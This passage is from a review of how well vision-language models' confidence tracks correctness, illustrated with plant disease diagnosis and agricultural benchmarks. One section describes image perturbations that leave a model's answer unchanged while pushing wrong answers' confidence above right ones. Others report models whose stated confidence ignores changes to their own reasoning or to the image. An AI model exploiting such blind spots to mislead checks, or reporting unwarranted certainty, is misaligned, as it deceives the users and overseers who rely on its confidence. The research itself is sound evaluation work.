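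In practice it has worked badly on images. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested it on five open VLMs with about 30,500 questions on everyday pictures, medical images, financial charts and college subjects. Averaged over the models, it had an ECE of 0.380 and an AUROC of 0.557, hardly better than chance. Most of its values were near 0 or 1, but the accuracy of the answers in those ranges was far from 0 or 1. Asking for a number in a second prompt worked better, with an ECE of 0.275 and an AUROC of 0.656, but the models gave nearly every answer, right or wrong, a value above 0.8.

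### Asking several times

A user can also ask the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. If eight of ten samples name frogeye, the confidence is 0.80. This takes ten full answers instead of one, and the result still has a standard error of about 0.13. It also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness. At a temperature of zero, the samples are practically identical and the confidence is always 1.

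Agreement between samples avoids both difficulties that token probability has with free text. The user can count "frogeye leaf spot" and "Cercospora sojina" as one answer, and each sample reasons separately, so doubts during reasoning show up as different answers. But if a model misreads Phyllosticta spots the same way every time, agreement will be perfect even though the answer is wrong.

Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, propose measuring a model's uncertainty by sampling captions of an image instead of answers. The more the captions differ, the less certain the model is. They found that this diversity predicts, without any labelled data, when a model will successfully decline uncertain cases. On ordinary photographs, telling models to abstain when unsure made them much more reliable. When asked to sort pictures of galaxies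 by shape, the models lacked the specialist knowledge, and their uncertainty could not be estimated reliably. Sorting leaf diseases is more like the galaxy task than like naming everyday objects.

### Taking the image away

If a model still answers "frogeye" when the photograph is replaced with a black image, it did not need the leaf to answer. It may have relied on the word "soybean" in the question and on how often frogeye appears in its training text. None of the four sources above can reveal this, because they are all based only on the model's behavior with the image present.

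In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi and colleagues repeated each question with a random photograph in place of the right one. The first token of the answer stayed the same in 30% of cases for Gemma-3-27B and 63% for DeepSeek-VL2, with the other three models in between. These shares probably overstate how often the models ignored the image. Almost 30% of the questions came from POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a certain object is in the picture. A random photograph will usually not contain the object either, so "no" can be right both times. Comparing only first tokens may also miss a change between disease names that start with the same word, such as bacterial blight and bacterial pustule.

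In the more worrying cases, the first token stayed the same and the answer was wrong, yet the model had given that token a probability above 0.8. This happened on 4% to 14% of all questions, depending on the model. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* reports a similar pattern for the 20% of answers that the image influenced least. On HallusionBench, a test designed to provoke visual mistakes, 25% to 30% of these answers were wrong even though their token probability was above the median for that model and test. On POPE, the share was 5% to 15%.

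Khanmohammadi and colleagues then used the comparison to train a better confidence score. They recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it began to answer, once with the real image and once with a black one. A small separate network, called a probe, learned to predict from the state whether the answer would be right. Its training used 20,000 questions with known outcomes and included a penalty for each question the model had answered correctly:

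penalty = max(0, γ − (p_real − p_blank))

Here p_real and p_blank are the probe's confidence with the real and the black image, and γ is the smallest difference that avoids a penalty. If γ is 0.20 and the confidence is 0.80 with the real image and 0.75 with the black one, the penalty is 0.15. After training, the probe uses only the real image.

The probe reached an average ECE of 0.071 and an AUROC of 0.786. A probe of the same design without the black images reached 0.093 and 0.766, so the comparison with a black image accounts for only a small part of the probe's lead over stated confidence. Most of the lead comes from the internal states and the 20,000 graded answers, which the prompting methods did not use. Users of commercial models cannot train such a probe because they lack access to the model's internal states.

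### Stated numbers against token probabilities

Researchers often claim that a model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its internal probabilities. This claim goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which studied text models. Earlier work had found that language models had well-calibrated probabilities after pretraining on large amounts of text, but that fine-tuning on human feedback, which turns them into chat assistants, seemed to worsen calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that the confidence stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was typically better calibrated than their probabilities on three sets of factual questions, often with half the ECE.

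Tian and colleagues estimated the probabilities in that comparison from ten samples per question, so the stated numbers did better than agreement among a few answers, not token probabilities in the strict sense. They also asked the model for several guesses with a probability for each. A grower could use such a prompt to find out which disease is second most likely.

Dang and colleagues made the comparison using images and real token probabilities. They tested five small open VLMs and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives some of their results on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, and on the harder MMStar.

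| Model and test | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.913 | 0.697 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 0.284 | 0.217 | 0.740 | 0.590 |
| GPT-4o mini, MMStar | 0.437 | 0.191 | 0.658 | 0.619 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 0.044 | 0.376 | 0.904 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 0.123 | 0.293 | 0.683 | 0.439 |

On these two tests and a third, ConBench, the token probability had a higher AUROC than the stated number for all seven models. For the two OpenAI models, the stated number had the lower ECE on all three tests, which agrees with the finding from 2023, but for the open models, the token probability had the lower ECE in 13 of 15 comparisons. Since calibration is easier to repair than ordering, the token probability is usually the better starting point for anyone who has access to it. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When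 They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* also found that the token probability was far better at detecting mistakes on degraded food photographs.

There are exceptions, such as MMMU-Pro, the set of exam-style questions, where four of the open models had higher AUROCs for stated confidence (0.58 to 0.78) than for token confidence (0.32 to 0.57). Dang and colleagues conclude that neither source is reliable at every level of difficulty. One of their most striking examples, a token ECE of 0.549 for GPT-4o on the diagram questions in AI2D, is doubtful. Their other figures for the same test imply that GPT-4o got only about 21% of the questions right, which is no better than guessing among four options. An error in extracting its answers seems more likely than a sudden failure of its confidence.

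Temperature can affect stated confidence too. When Dang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, the ECE of stated confidence on MMMU-Pro fell from about 0.56 to about 0.46. The change made little difference on most of the other tests.

### Changing what the model wrote

Many VLMs describe the image and reason about it before they answer. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on how well it does this. They mainly used Qwen3-VL, a family of open VLMs, and asked mathematical questions with pictures. The model described the picture, wrote out its reasoning, answered, and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with a clearly different version, kept the other two, and measured how the probabilities of the eleven possible ratings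 changed.

They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They counted anything up to 0.1 as almost no change. For example, if a model first assigns 80% probability to a rating of 9 and 20% to a rating of 8, then assigns 50% to each, the divergence is 0.07 and the mean rating falls from 8.8 to 8.5.

In the version with 4 billion parameters, the ratings hardly changed in about 40% of cases when the description was different, in 18% to 23% when the reasoning was different, and in 58% to 72% when the answer was different. The last result is the oddest, because each question has only one right answer. A rating that stays at 0.9 when the answer changes must be too high for at least one of the two answers. The ratings of a second model, trained with a method called VL-Calibration to state better confidence,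 responded even less. They hardly changed in 82% to 90% of cases when the description was different.

The divergence doesn't measure the direction or size of a change in confidence. If a model shifts all its probability from 9 to 8, the divergence is the same as if it had shifted it all to 0. Yang and colleagues therefore also wrote pairs of texts in which one version contained a single mistake, such as a wrong colour or count in the description. Averaged over the three parts, mean confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 was only 0.06 higher with the correct version in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.08 higher in the 8-billion-parameter model. Mistakes in the description had the least effect. If this carries over to leaves, a model would state nearly the same confidence after describing the spots correctly as after reporting grey fuzz in place of dark specks, the detail that separates frogeye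 from Phyllosticta.

In another test, Yang and colleagues hid part of the model's own text from it before it rated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more of the text, up to three quarters, then rose again when they hid all of it. They also found phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL's responses. In 78.5% of the places where such a phrase occurred, confidence changed by no more than 0.02 from just before the phrase to just after it.

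The number is still useful. Over ten sets of questions, VL-Calibration raised the smaller model's average AUROC from 0.537 to 0.764 and cut its ECE from 0.432 to 0.116, although the trained model's confidence rose slightly when it had no access to its own text. This is probably because the number reflects how hard the question or picture is and depends little on how the particular attempt went. It can therefore help decide which photographs an adviser should check, but a high number is no evidence that the model's description of the leaf is accurate. These findings come from small models and mostly from mathematics. Yang and colleagues found similarly weak effects in InternVL3.5-8B, but its language model also belongs to the Qwen family, so it is unclear whether large commercial models behave the same way.

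Changing the list of options can have just as little effect. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) applied eight uncertainty-estimation methods to 12 VLMs on questions about medical images. Hiding the correct option made accuracy collapse but barely changed the uncertainty. A grower would face the same problem with a leaf whose disease is missing from the list of candidates. The estimates were still somewhat useful, because uncertainty on the original question predicted which answers would collapse, but they were least reliable on the questions that were hardest for the models.

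### The same answer with a different confidence

Yang and colleagues changed the text and found that the confidence often stayed the same. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tried to change the confidence while keeping the answer the same. They made small alterations to an image, accepted only those that left every character of the model's answer unchanged, and recorded how far the confidence could fall or rise.

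The test covered seven confidence scores read from inside the model, including token probability and several probes. It used four open VLMs and three sets of questions about images, with 500 right and 500 wrong answers for each combination. On the original images, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83. The researchers then chose image alterations that lowered the confidence of right answers and raised that of wrong ones without changing any answer. The median AUROC fell to 0.09 or less in all 12 combinations, which means that wrong answers almost always had higher confidence than right ones.

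Khanmohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full access to a network can push almost any quantity it computes up or down. Their result also shows that a model's confidence can change while its answer stays the same, even though the model computes both from the same image. The experiment can't show how often this happens with ordinary photographs, which haven't been deliberately altered, and its main results leave out stated confidence.

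The distinction matters for look-alike classes. Suppose a model answers "frogeye" for two leaves and is right about only one. Because the answers are the same, only the confidence can show which leaf needs a second look. The confidence will not help if it changes with small image details unrelated to the disease.

### Testimony or measurement

A position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, argues that stated confidence should not be judged by its calibration at all. According to the paper, calibration suits signals that resemble measurements, such as a trained classifier's scores, whereas a VLM's statement that "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, like a witness's report of what they saw. Trust in a witness depends instead on whether their confidence drops when someone gives them good grounds for doubt, and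 whether it fits both the reasons they give and what was there to see.

The paper illustrates this with 30 image-classification items given to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tests included adding noise, covering part of the image, challenging the answer in words, and applying pressure without giving a reason. The model supported its answers with specific visual details, but its confidence stayed near the maximum under mild degradation, even though those details had become harder to see.

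The standards are sensible, but they do not show that calibration is the wrong test, because a report can be testimony and still be scored against outcomes. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is also making an assertion based on evidence, and Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for such forecasts. The contrast between testimony and measurement is also less sharp than it looks. A token probability measures how likely a word is to appear, and it too must be compared with known answers before anyone can use it to judge correctness.

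Calibration can also detect the failure in the example if one scores clear and degraded images separately. If accuracy drops from 90% to 70% while the stated confidence stays at 0.95, the overconfidence gap grows from 5 to 25 points. The paper is right that a single score for all images can hide this. The two standards disagree only when the image gets worse but accuracy doesn't. A constant confidence is then well calibrated, but it still seems less trustworthy, like a witness who doesn't mention a poor view. A grower deciding whether to spray needs the calibrated number, but a confidence that doesn't respond to image quality is a useful warning that the calibration may not last when the photographs get worse still.

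### What a trained confidence follows

Researchers can also train a model to predict its own accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what ten small text models learn from this training. Each model estimated its chance of being right before it answered a multiple-choice question. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and none involved images.

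Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics absent from the training questions. Part of the improvement may come from a change of method, since the estimates after training came from a probe instead of the models' words.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with two quantities. The first was accuracy, which they defined as the probability the model gave to the correct option. The second was output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours some option, whether or not it is the right one:

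consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a leaf has Phyllosticta leaf spot and the model gives frogeye 0.97 and each of the three other options 0.01, the model's consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01.

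On the arithmetic questions, whose topics were close to the training topics, the trained confidence followed accuracy. For one model, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On the medical questions, whose topics were further from the training topics, the same model's confidence followed consistency more closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency instead when they were tested on science or medicine. As a result, the models remained confident on many unfamiliar questions where they reliably chose the same wrong option.

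Yax and colleagues argue that this happens because a model always has access to how strongly it favours an answer, but can learn that a strongly favoured answer is wrong only from similar examples. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* adds that language models with similar accuracy can differ sharply in overconfidence, depending on whether they rely on intact memory, partial or outdated memory, or evidence supplied with the question.

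If VLMs learn in the same way, training on general image questions would lower a model's confidence when its predictions are split between frogeye and Phyllosticta. It would have little effect on a model that consistently labels every Phyllosticta leaf as frogeye. Lowering confidence in that case would require training on correctly labeled Phyllosticta leaves, or something very similar.

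## Accuracy on classes that look alike

On look-alike classes, the same model can get almost everything wrong or about two thirds right, depending on how the question is worded and which wrong answers it has to rule out. The accuracy that its stated confidence has to match therefore changes with the test setup.

### Twenty-seven agricultural datasets

Ranario and Earles (2025) ran the broadest test, in *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?* They combined 27 public datasets, which together contain 248,000 images in 162 classes, and tested on 30% of each dataset. The classes cover plant diseases, pests and damage, and plant and weed species. The VLMs included GPT-5, Gemini-3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, all from 2025, and several open models. None received reference examples or extra training.

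When the models chose from a list of categories, Gemini-3 Pro had the highest average across the tasks, at 62%. The best open model, Qwen-VL-72B, reached 42%. When the models had to answer in a sentence of their own, GPT-5 scored highest, at 21%, under text matching, which rejects synonyms. When a language model judged the answers instead, Gemini-3 Pro led with 30%. The abstract describes this as a rise from 21% to 30%, but the two figures belong to different models, and GPT-5 rose only to 25%.

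Text matching can also count a wrong answer as correct when look-alike classes have similar names. Ranario and Earles accepted any answer whose spelling was at least 60% similar to the label. By the measure they used, "early blight" and "late blight" are about 70% similar, so either would be accepted for the other.

YOLO11, an image classifier trained for these tasks, performed much better than every VLM on all of them. The comparison favours YOLO11, which learned from labelled images, presumably from the same datasets and with the same cameras and backgrounds, while the VLMs had only the class names. Its lead shows that the photographs contain enough information to separate the classes, but not that YOLO11 would do as well on a new farm.

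Trained classifiers aren't always more accurate than VLMs. In *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026), Gemma 4 E4B, a small VLM from Google, got 68.5% right on PlantDoc, 4.6 points more than the trained classifier ConvNeXt-Tiny. PlantDoc has few training images per class, and the VLM may have seen some of its web images during training.

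### One model, three question formats

In *AgriPath*, Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open VLM from 2025, the same images and changed only the question. The images show 16 crops and fall into 65 classes, each pairing a crop with a disease or with "healthy".

They scored the answers with macro-F1. For one disease, precision is the share of the model's answers naming it that are right, and recall is the share of leaves with the disease that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

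F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Macro-recall is averaged the same way and equals the mean per-class accuracy.

| Question | Answers naming a valid class | Macro-recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the crop and disease | 69.6% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Same, with all 65 classes listed | 91.1% | 15.4 | 10.6 |
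| Choose among four classes | 94.9% | 66.6 | 66.9 |

Random guessing among the 65 classes gives an F1 of 1.9, so the model did hardly better than chance on the plain question. Unusable answers explain only part of this. About 70% of its answers named a valid class, and nearly all of those were wrong. The smaller 3B version's F1 of 24.6 on the four-option question mostly reflects how poorly it followed the format instructions, since only 21.3% of its answers were usable.

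A test with four options can make a weak model look competent, because a model that can only narrow the diagnosis down to nine candidates can still score 67%. Suppose a model always ranks the right class ninth out of 65. It will never choose correctly from the full list. But if the three wrong options are drawn at random, 67% of the questions will include none of the eight classes it prefers, and it will get those right.

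The number of answer options affects measured overconfidence. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B output a confidence of 0.90 for every answer, its overconfidence gap would be about 0.23 with four options and 0.75 with the full list, even though its ability to recognize plant diseases would be the same.

The format has less effect on everyday objects. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested GPT-4o on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, leaving out most of the animal species that only experts can tell apart. The model got 70.9% right with open answers and 75.4% with all 1,000 names in the prompt. GPT-4o is stronger than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which may explain part of the difference between their results, but the contrast suggests that a list helps most when a model doesn't know the names or doesn't connect them with what it sees. Correcting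 the label errors raised GPT-4o's best score from 76.4% to 82.4%.

### Wrong options from the same crop

Kisel and colleagues also found that multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10–15% when the wrong options were classes that a trained classifier tends to confuse with the right one, rather than random classes. Two plant disease benchmarks differ in a similar way.

Nguyen Quoc and colleagues built the LeafBench question set from LeafNet. Each question has four options, often from different crops. One sample question about an apple leaf lists apple black rot, apple scab, rice brown spot and tea red leaf. A model that recognises the apple leaf can rule out two of these options. GPT-4o named the right disease in 85.3% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 78.5%.

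GPT-4o's other scores suggest that it did rely on the crop. It identified the crop 85.6% of the time but the main symptom only 51.6% of the time. A model that recognises diseases more reliably than the symptoms that define them is probably getting many of its answers by elimination. However, the symptom questions may also have been harder because their wording is longer and more varied.

*AgroBench*, by Shinoda, Inoue and colleagues, makes the wrong options harder to eliminate. Its disease questions cover 682 crop-disease combinations, and the four wrong options are diseases with similar symptoms or common diseases of the same plant. GPT-4o got 64.2% right and Gemini 1.5 Pro 62.9%, against about 22% for guessing. The wrong options may not account for the whole 21-point difference between GPT-4o's scores on AgroBench and LeafBench, because the images also differ. Students with at least a first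 degree in agriculture got only 25% of a small sample right without using the internet, so the questions require specialist knowledge.

AgroBench also shows that a model can often recommend the right treatment for a diseased plant without identifying the disease. GPT-4o chose the right treatment in 87.4% of the questions with the photograph and 72.6% without it, because many diseases call for similar measures. Without the photograph, its accuracy on naming the disease was 1.9%.

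When all the questions are about one crop, a model can't eliminate answers by identifying the crop. In *TomaMMU* (2026), a benchmark of tomato leaf diseases, Gemini 2.0 Flash told healthy leaves from diseased ones 91.0% of the time but named the disease correctly only 47.5% of the time.

Ranario and Earles also conclude that options from other crops inflate accuracy, but their experiment doesn't clearly support this. They gave two Qwen models lists of options that included "none of the above", which was the right answer to 30% of the questions. Both models did best when the options came from one crop and the prompt named the plant. The 7B model scored 42% and the 72B model 45%. Knowing the plant, and perhaps having a shorter list, may have helped more than the similarity of the options hurt. Both scores are still low, since a model that always answered "none of the above" would get 30%.

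### Where the errors arise

A VLM can go wrong at three points. The image encoder may lose the details that separate two diseases. The language model may receive those details but not have learned which disease they belong to. Or it may have learned both diseases well and still output the wrong name.

Ranario, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report*, looked for the details in the encoder's output. They used 13,350 test images from 118 datasets, with 962 classes in all. For each image, they took the embeddings of all patches from the encoder's last layer, before the projector, and averaged them into a single list of numbers, v. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that gives each class c the score

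score(c) = w_c · v + b_c

and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights w_c and the constants b_c, and the encoder stays as it was. Because the probe can do no more than add up weighted features, it can succeed only if the encoder has already separated the classes fairly well. The training images came from the same datasets but not from the test set.

The table compares the probe on the encoder of Gemma-4-31B, an open VLM from 2026, with the full model's answers to open-ended questions, which a language model scored.

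| Task | Probe on the encoder (macro-F1) | Open answers (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.68 | 0.297 |
| Pests and damage | 0.60 | 0.185 |
| Produce quality | 0.69 | 0.403 |
| Species | 0.78 | 0.195 |

On disease, the encoder matched DINOv3, a strong vision-only model that scored 0.67. Ranario and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty comes after the encoder, in connecting what it captures to the right terms.

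They also warn that the two columns are not directly comparable and that the gap is suggestive evidence rather than a measurement. The probe learned from labelled examples and chose from a fixed list, while the VLM had neither. The probe's classes also came from many datasets at once, so it could use the background or lighting to recognise the dataset and rule out most diseases. Noyan's result with eight border pixels in PlantVillage shows how informative such clues can be.

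*AgriPath* provides a closer comparison because it tested the same model in both conditions. When Mooraj and colleagues trained only the language side of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its F1 reached 89.9, compared with 90.5 when they also trained the vision encoder. The original encoder therefore already supplied nearly all the detail this test required. However, the training and test photographs came from the same sources, so some of that detail may again have been in the background.

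Other encoders scored lower in the probe test by Ranario and colleagues. The encoder of Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.09 to 0.13 across the four tasks, and that of Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.36 to 0.51. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because averaging all patches could hide details in a few small spots that the language model, which receives the patches separately, could still use. The frozen features of YOLO11 also scored low, at 0.17 to 0.33, although fully trained YOLO11 classifiers had beaten every VLM on the 27 datasets.

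Studies of other subjects also disagree about what limits fine-grained recognition. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) attributes poor recognition largely to the language model's response, and found that a larger language model did not solve the problem. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, found that a better encoder helped fine-grained classification more than other tasks, while a better language model helped all tasks equally. Both findings can be true, since a model can fail to use much of what its encoder captures and still benefit from a better encoder. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, used about a million questions on subjects such as birds, cars and aircraft and found weaknesses at every stage. In specialised fields such as satellite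 imagery, models had more trouble understanding the categories than telling the images apart.

Separating missing knowledge from a poor choice between known names is harder. Shinoda and colleagues read GPT-4o's written reasoning for about a hundred of its mistakes and attributed 52% to a lack of knowledge, 33% to misreading the image and 8% to faulty reasoning. However, these mistakes came from all seven tasks in *AgroBench*, including questions about farm machinery, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

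An experiment by Ranario and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they made Gemma work through a diagnostic checklist before answering, its accuracy on diseases fell from 29.7% to 23.0%. Generating several answers and selecting the best one left accuracy almost unchanged, at 29.5%. If Gemma had the knowledge to identify the diseases and its errors came only from too little deliberation, these methods should have helped. The most likely weak point, at least for this model, is the link between visual features and disease names.

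### What makes two diseases hard to tell apart

Identifying the crop first greatly reduces the number of diseases a model has to choose from. Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis*, trained a classifier covering 285 diseases for Digital Green, an organisation that advises smallholder farmers. Once the classifier has identified the crop, it chooses only from diseases known to occur on that crop, typically about ten. If it misidentifies the crop, however, it can exclude the correct disease.

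Shared symptoms cause the most obvious errors among diseases of the same crop. Mooraj and colleagues show a potato leaf that a CLIP-style model scored 45% for late blight and 42% for early blight. Both diseases cause irregular dead patches and yellowing, but they require different treatment. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* lists both blights among the six PlantDoc classes on which ConvNeXt-Tiny did worst, with F1 scores below 0.42.

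A model can fail to use the affected part of the plant as a clue. In one of the *AgroBench* examples, GPT-4o rejected the right answer, Sclerotinia blight, because it detected no white mould. It chose Cylindrocladium black rot, a disease more common on roots, although the photograph showed symptoms on the stem. Datasets that contain only leaf photographs can't reveal this kind of error.

Disease stage probably matters too, since many spots look alike when they first appear, but there is little evidence on how much it matters. *AgriPath*, for example, does not give the disease stage for its images.

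Even after training on both laboratory and field photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an F1 of 92.8 on laboratory photographs and 78.4 on field photographs. After training on laboratory photographs alone, it scored 24.6 on field photographs, and ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 6.3. These scores were low partly because some diseases appear only in the field photographs and so were absent from the training data. For a fairer comparison, Mooraj and colleagues selected 12 classes with a balanced mix of both kinds of photograph and used the models trained on both. F1 was then about 11 points lower on field photographs for the VLM and 12 points lower for the conventional classifier. This comparison used at most 23 field images per class.

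### Results from 2026 models

Ganesh and colleagues tested newer models on photographs that farmers in Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria had sent in, usually from cheap phones. On 7,636 of these, GPT-5.4 gave the right diagnosis for 40.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 39.1%. The best of the trained classifiers reached 73.3%. Both VLMs identified the crop in more than 86% of the photographs, so most of their errors were in identifying the disease or pest.

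The two VLMs have almost the same accuracy across all the photographs, but GPT-5.4 gave no usable diagnosis for 42.5% of them, compared with 14.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When they did give a diagnosis, GPT-5.4 was right about 70% of the time and Gemini about 46%. A stated confidence of 0.70 would therefore match GPT-5.4's accuracy on the photographs it diagnosed, but would be 30 points higher than its accuracy on all of them.

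Five models, not plant pathologists, chose the labels in this test by vote. GPT-5.4 was one of the five, which probably raised its score, and the trained classifier had learned from labels made in the same way. All the figures measure agreement with that vote, so a mistake shared by most of the five would count as the right answer.

*MACE* (Roy, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 identified diseases in ten crops. With each photograph, the models received a list of candidate diseases and written descriptions of symptoms, but no reference examples. The researchers had removed near-duplicates and any image that showed the disease's name. Sonnet got 42.8% right on one set of 1,000 photographs and 50.7% on another 600 from different collections. Haiku got 37.0% and 42.5%.

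Averages like these hide large differences between crops. In the set of 1,000, Sonnet was right about 66% of the potato photographs but only 22% of the corn and tomato photographs. With 100 photographs per crop, each figure is uncertain by about nine points either way, far too little to explain the difference.

Sonnet 5.5's results are far below the 85.3% that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, achieved on LeafBench, but the tests use different images, crops and wrong options, so comparing them can't show whether models have improved or got worse, or by how much. Neither Sonnet nor Haiku is Anthropic's largest model, and a larger one might do better. Still, even with a list of candidates and a description of every disease, a recent model was right not much more than half the time.

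### Sure of the group, unsure of the member

VLMs sometimes give answers that are too general to count as correct. Mooraj and colleagues found that VLMs sometimes answered "leaf spot" or "tomato spot", which counted as errors because they fit several of the 65 classes. Ganesh and colleagues found that 29.5% of their fine-tuned VLM's wrong crop answers named a plant family, such as "cucurbit" for cucumber. Yu and colleagues also found that recognition became less reliable as the categories became finer.

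This could be a source of overconfidence. The probability of a specific disease is the probability of its group multiplied by the probability of that disease within the group:

P(frogeye) = P(leaf spot) × P(frogeye | leaf spot)

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time that a leaf has some kind of leaf spot, and in those cases it names the correct kind 40% of the time. When it answers "frogeye leaf spot", its confidence should be 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. If it states 0.95 because the leaf clearly has some kind of leaf spot, that confidence is well calibrated for the group but 57 percentage points too high for the specific disease.

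This is a hypothesis, because the leaf disease studies described here report how often models were right, not whether their stated confidence reflected recognition of the group of similar diseases or of the specific disease. A model's scores can also show uncertainty between similar classes, as when the CLIP-style model divided its score almost evenly between the two potato blights.

A direct test would be to ask a VLM for the group and the disease, with a separate confidence for each, on several hundred labelled leaves. If the hypothesis is right, the two confidence values will be close even where the model often confuses diseases within the group. The overconfidence gap should also be wider when the wrong options are similar diseases of the same crop than when they are diseases of other crops.

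## Does stated confidence track correctness on images?

Most studies that ask VLMs to state their confidence find it too high, though few of these studies use classes that look alike. Some measure only calibration, while those that also measure ranking (whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones) often find conflicting results on the two measures.

### Exam questions, videos and mathematics

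Xuan and colleagues ran the broadest test, presented at EMNLP 2025. They sorted VLMs into three categories. Instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4.1, learn mainly to follow requests. Text reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, reason in words before they answer. Visual reasoning models, here OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, also use images in their reasoning. The questions covered image understanding, video, visual facts and mathematics.

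On the exam-style questions in MMMU-Pro, the ECE was 0.321 for GPT-4.1, 0.245 for o1, 0.174 for o4-mini and 0.047 for o3. Accuracy does not explain this order, since o1 had a higher ECE than o4-mini even though it answered slightly more questions correctly (70.4% against 68.7%).

The published figures also show roughly how much each model's confidence changed from test to test. ECE is never smaller than the overconfidence gap, so a model's mean confidence is at most its accuracy plus its ECE, and equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. In the table, VideoMMMU is a set of questions about instructional videos, and MathVision is a set of math problems with pictures.

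| Test | GPT-4.1: accuracy | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: highest possible mean confidence | o3: accuracy | o3: ECE | o3: highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMMMU, perception | 0.749 | 0.225 | 0.97 | 0.746 | 0.073 | 0.82 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.97 | 0.737 | 0.047 | 0.78 |
| MathVision | 0.430 | 0.535 | 0.97 | 0.560 | 0.111 | 0.67 |
| VideoMMMU, adaptation | 0.408 | 0.549 | 0.96 | 0.417 | 0.092 | 0.51 |

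Xuan and colleagues found that most instruction-tuned models were overconfident over a wide range of confidence levels. GPT-4.1 therefore probably stated an average confidence close to 0.96 in all four tests, although its accuracy fell from 75% to 41%. In contrast, o3's confidence fell with its accuracy. By the same reasoning, its mean confidence was at least 0.67 on the perception questions and at most 0.51 on the adaptation questions.

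This shows that o3 is less confident on harder tests, but not that, within a test, it is less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. The broadest study of stated confidence in VLMs leaves that question open because its main results don't include AUROC, which measures it.

Xuan and colleagues credit o3's better calibration to reasoning with images. That is plausible, but they tested only two such models, both from OpenAI, which has not published how it trained them. The advantage also varies. On MathVision, o4-mini had an ECE of 0.327. On science questions presented as pictures, o3 was slightly worse calibrated than GPT-4.1, with an ECE of 0.094 versus 0.081.

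The 24-point gap for o3 on MathVista, the other mathematical test, is doubtful. All ten models in the main comparison, from the smallest open model to o3, scored between 43% and 50% on it. The three OpenAI reasoning models scored higher on MathVision than on MathVista, while the other seven scored lower. Marking that rejected many correct MathVista answers would produce this pattern and make every model look more overconfident than it was.

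None of the tests is a fine-grained classification task. The closest is Visual SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions about images. Expected calibration error on it ranged from 0.069 for o4-mini to 0.476 for a small open reasoning model.

### Dishes photographed in the dark

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* comes closer, because its photographs are from Food-101. It used 100 test photographs, each in its original form and in 18 versions degraded by compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt or loss of resolution, each at three strengths. For each photograph, the model chose among four dishes and stated a confidence from 0 to 100.

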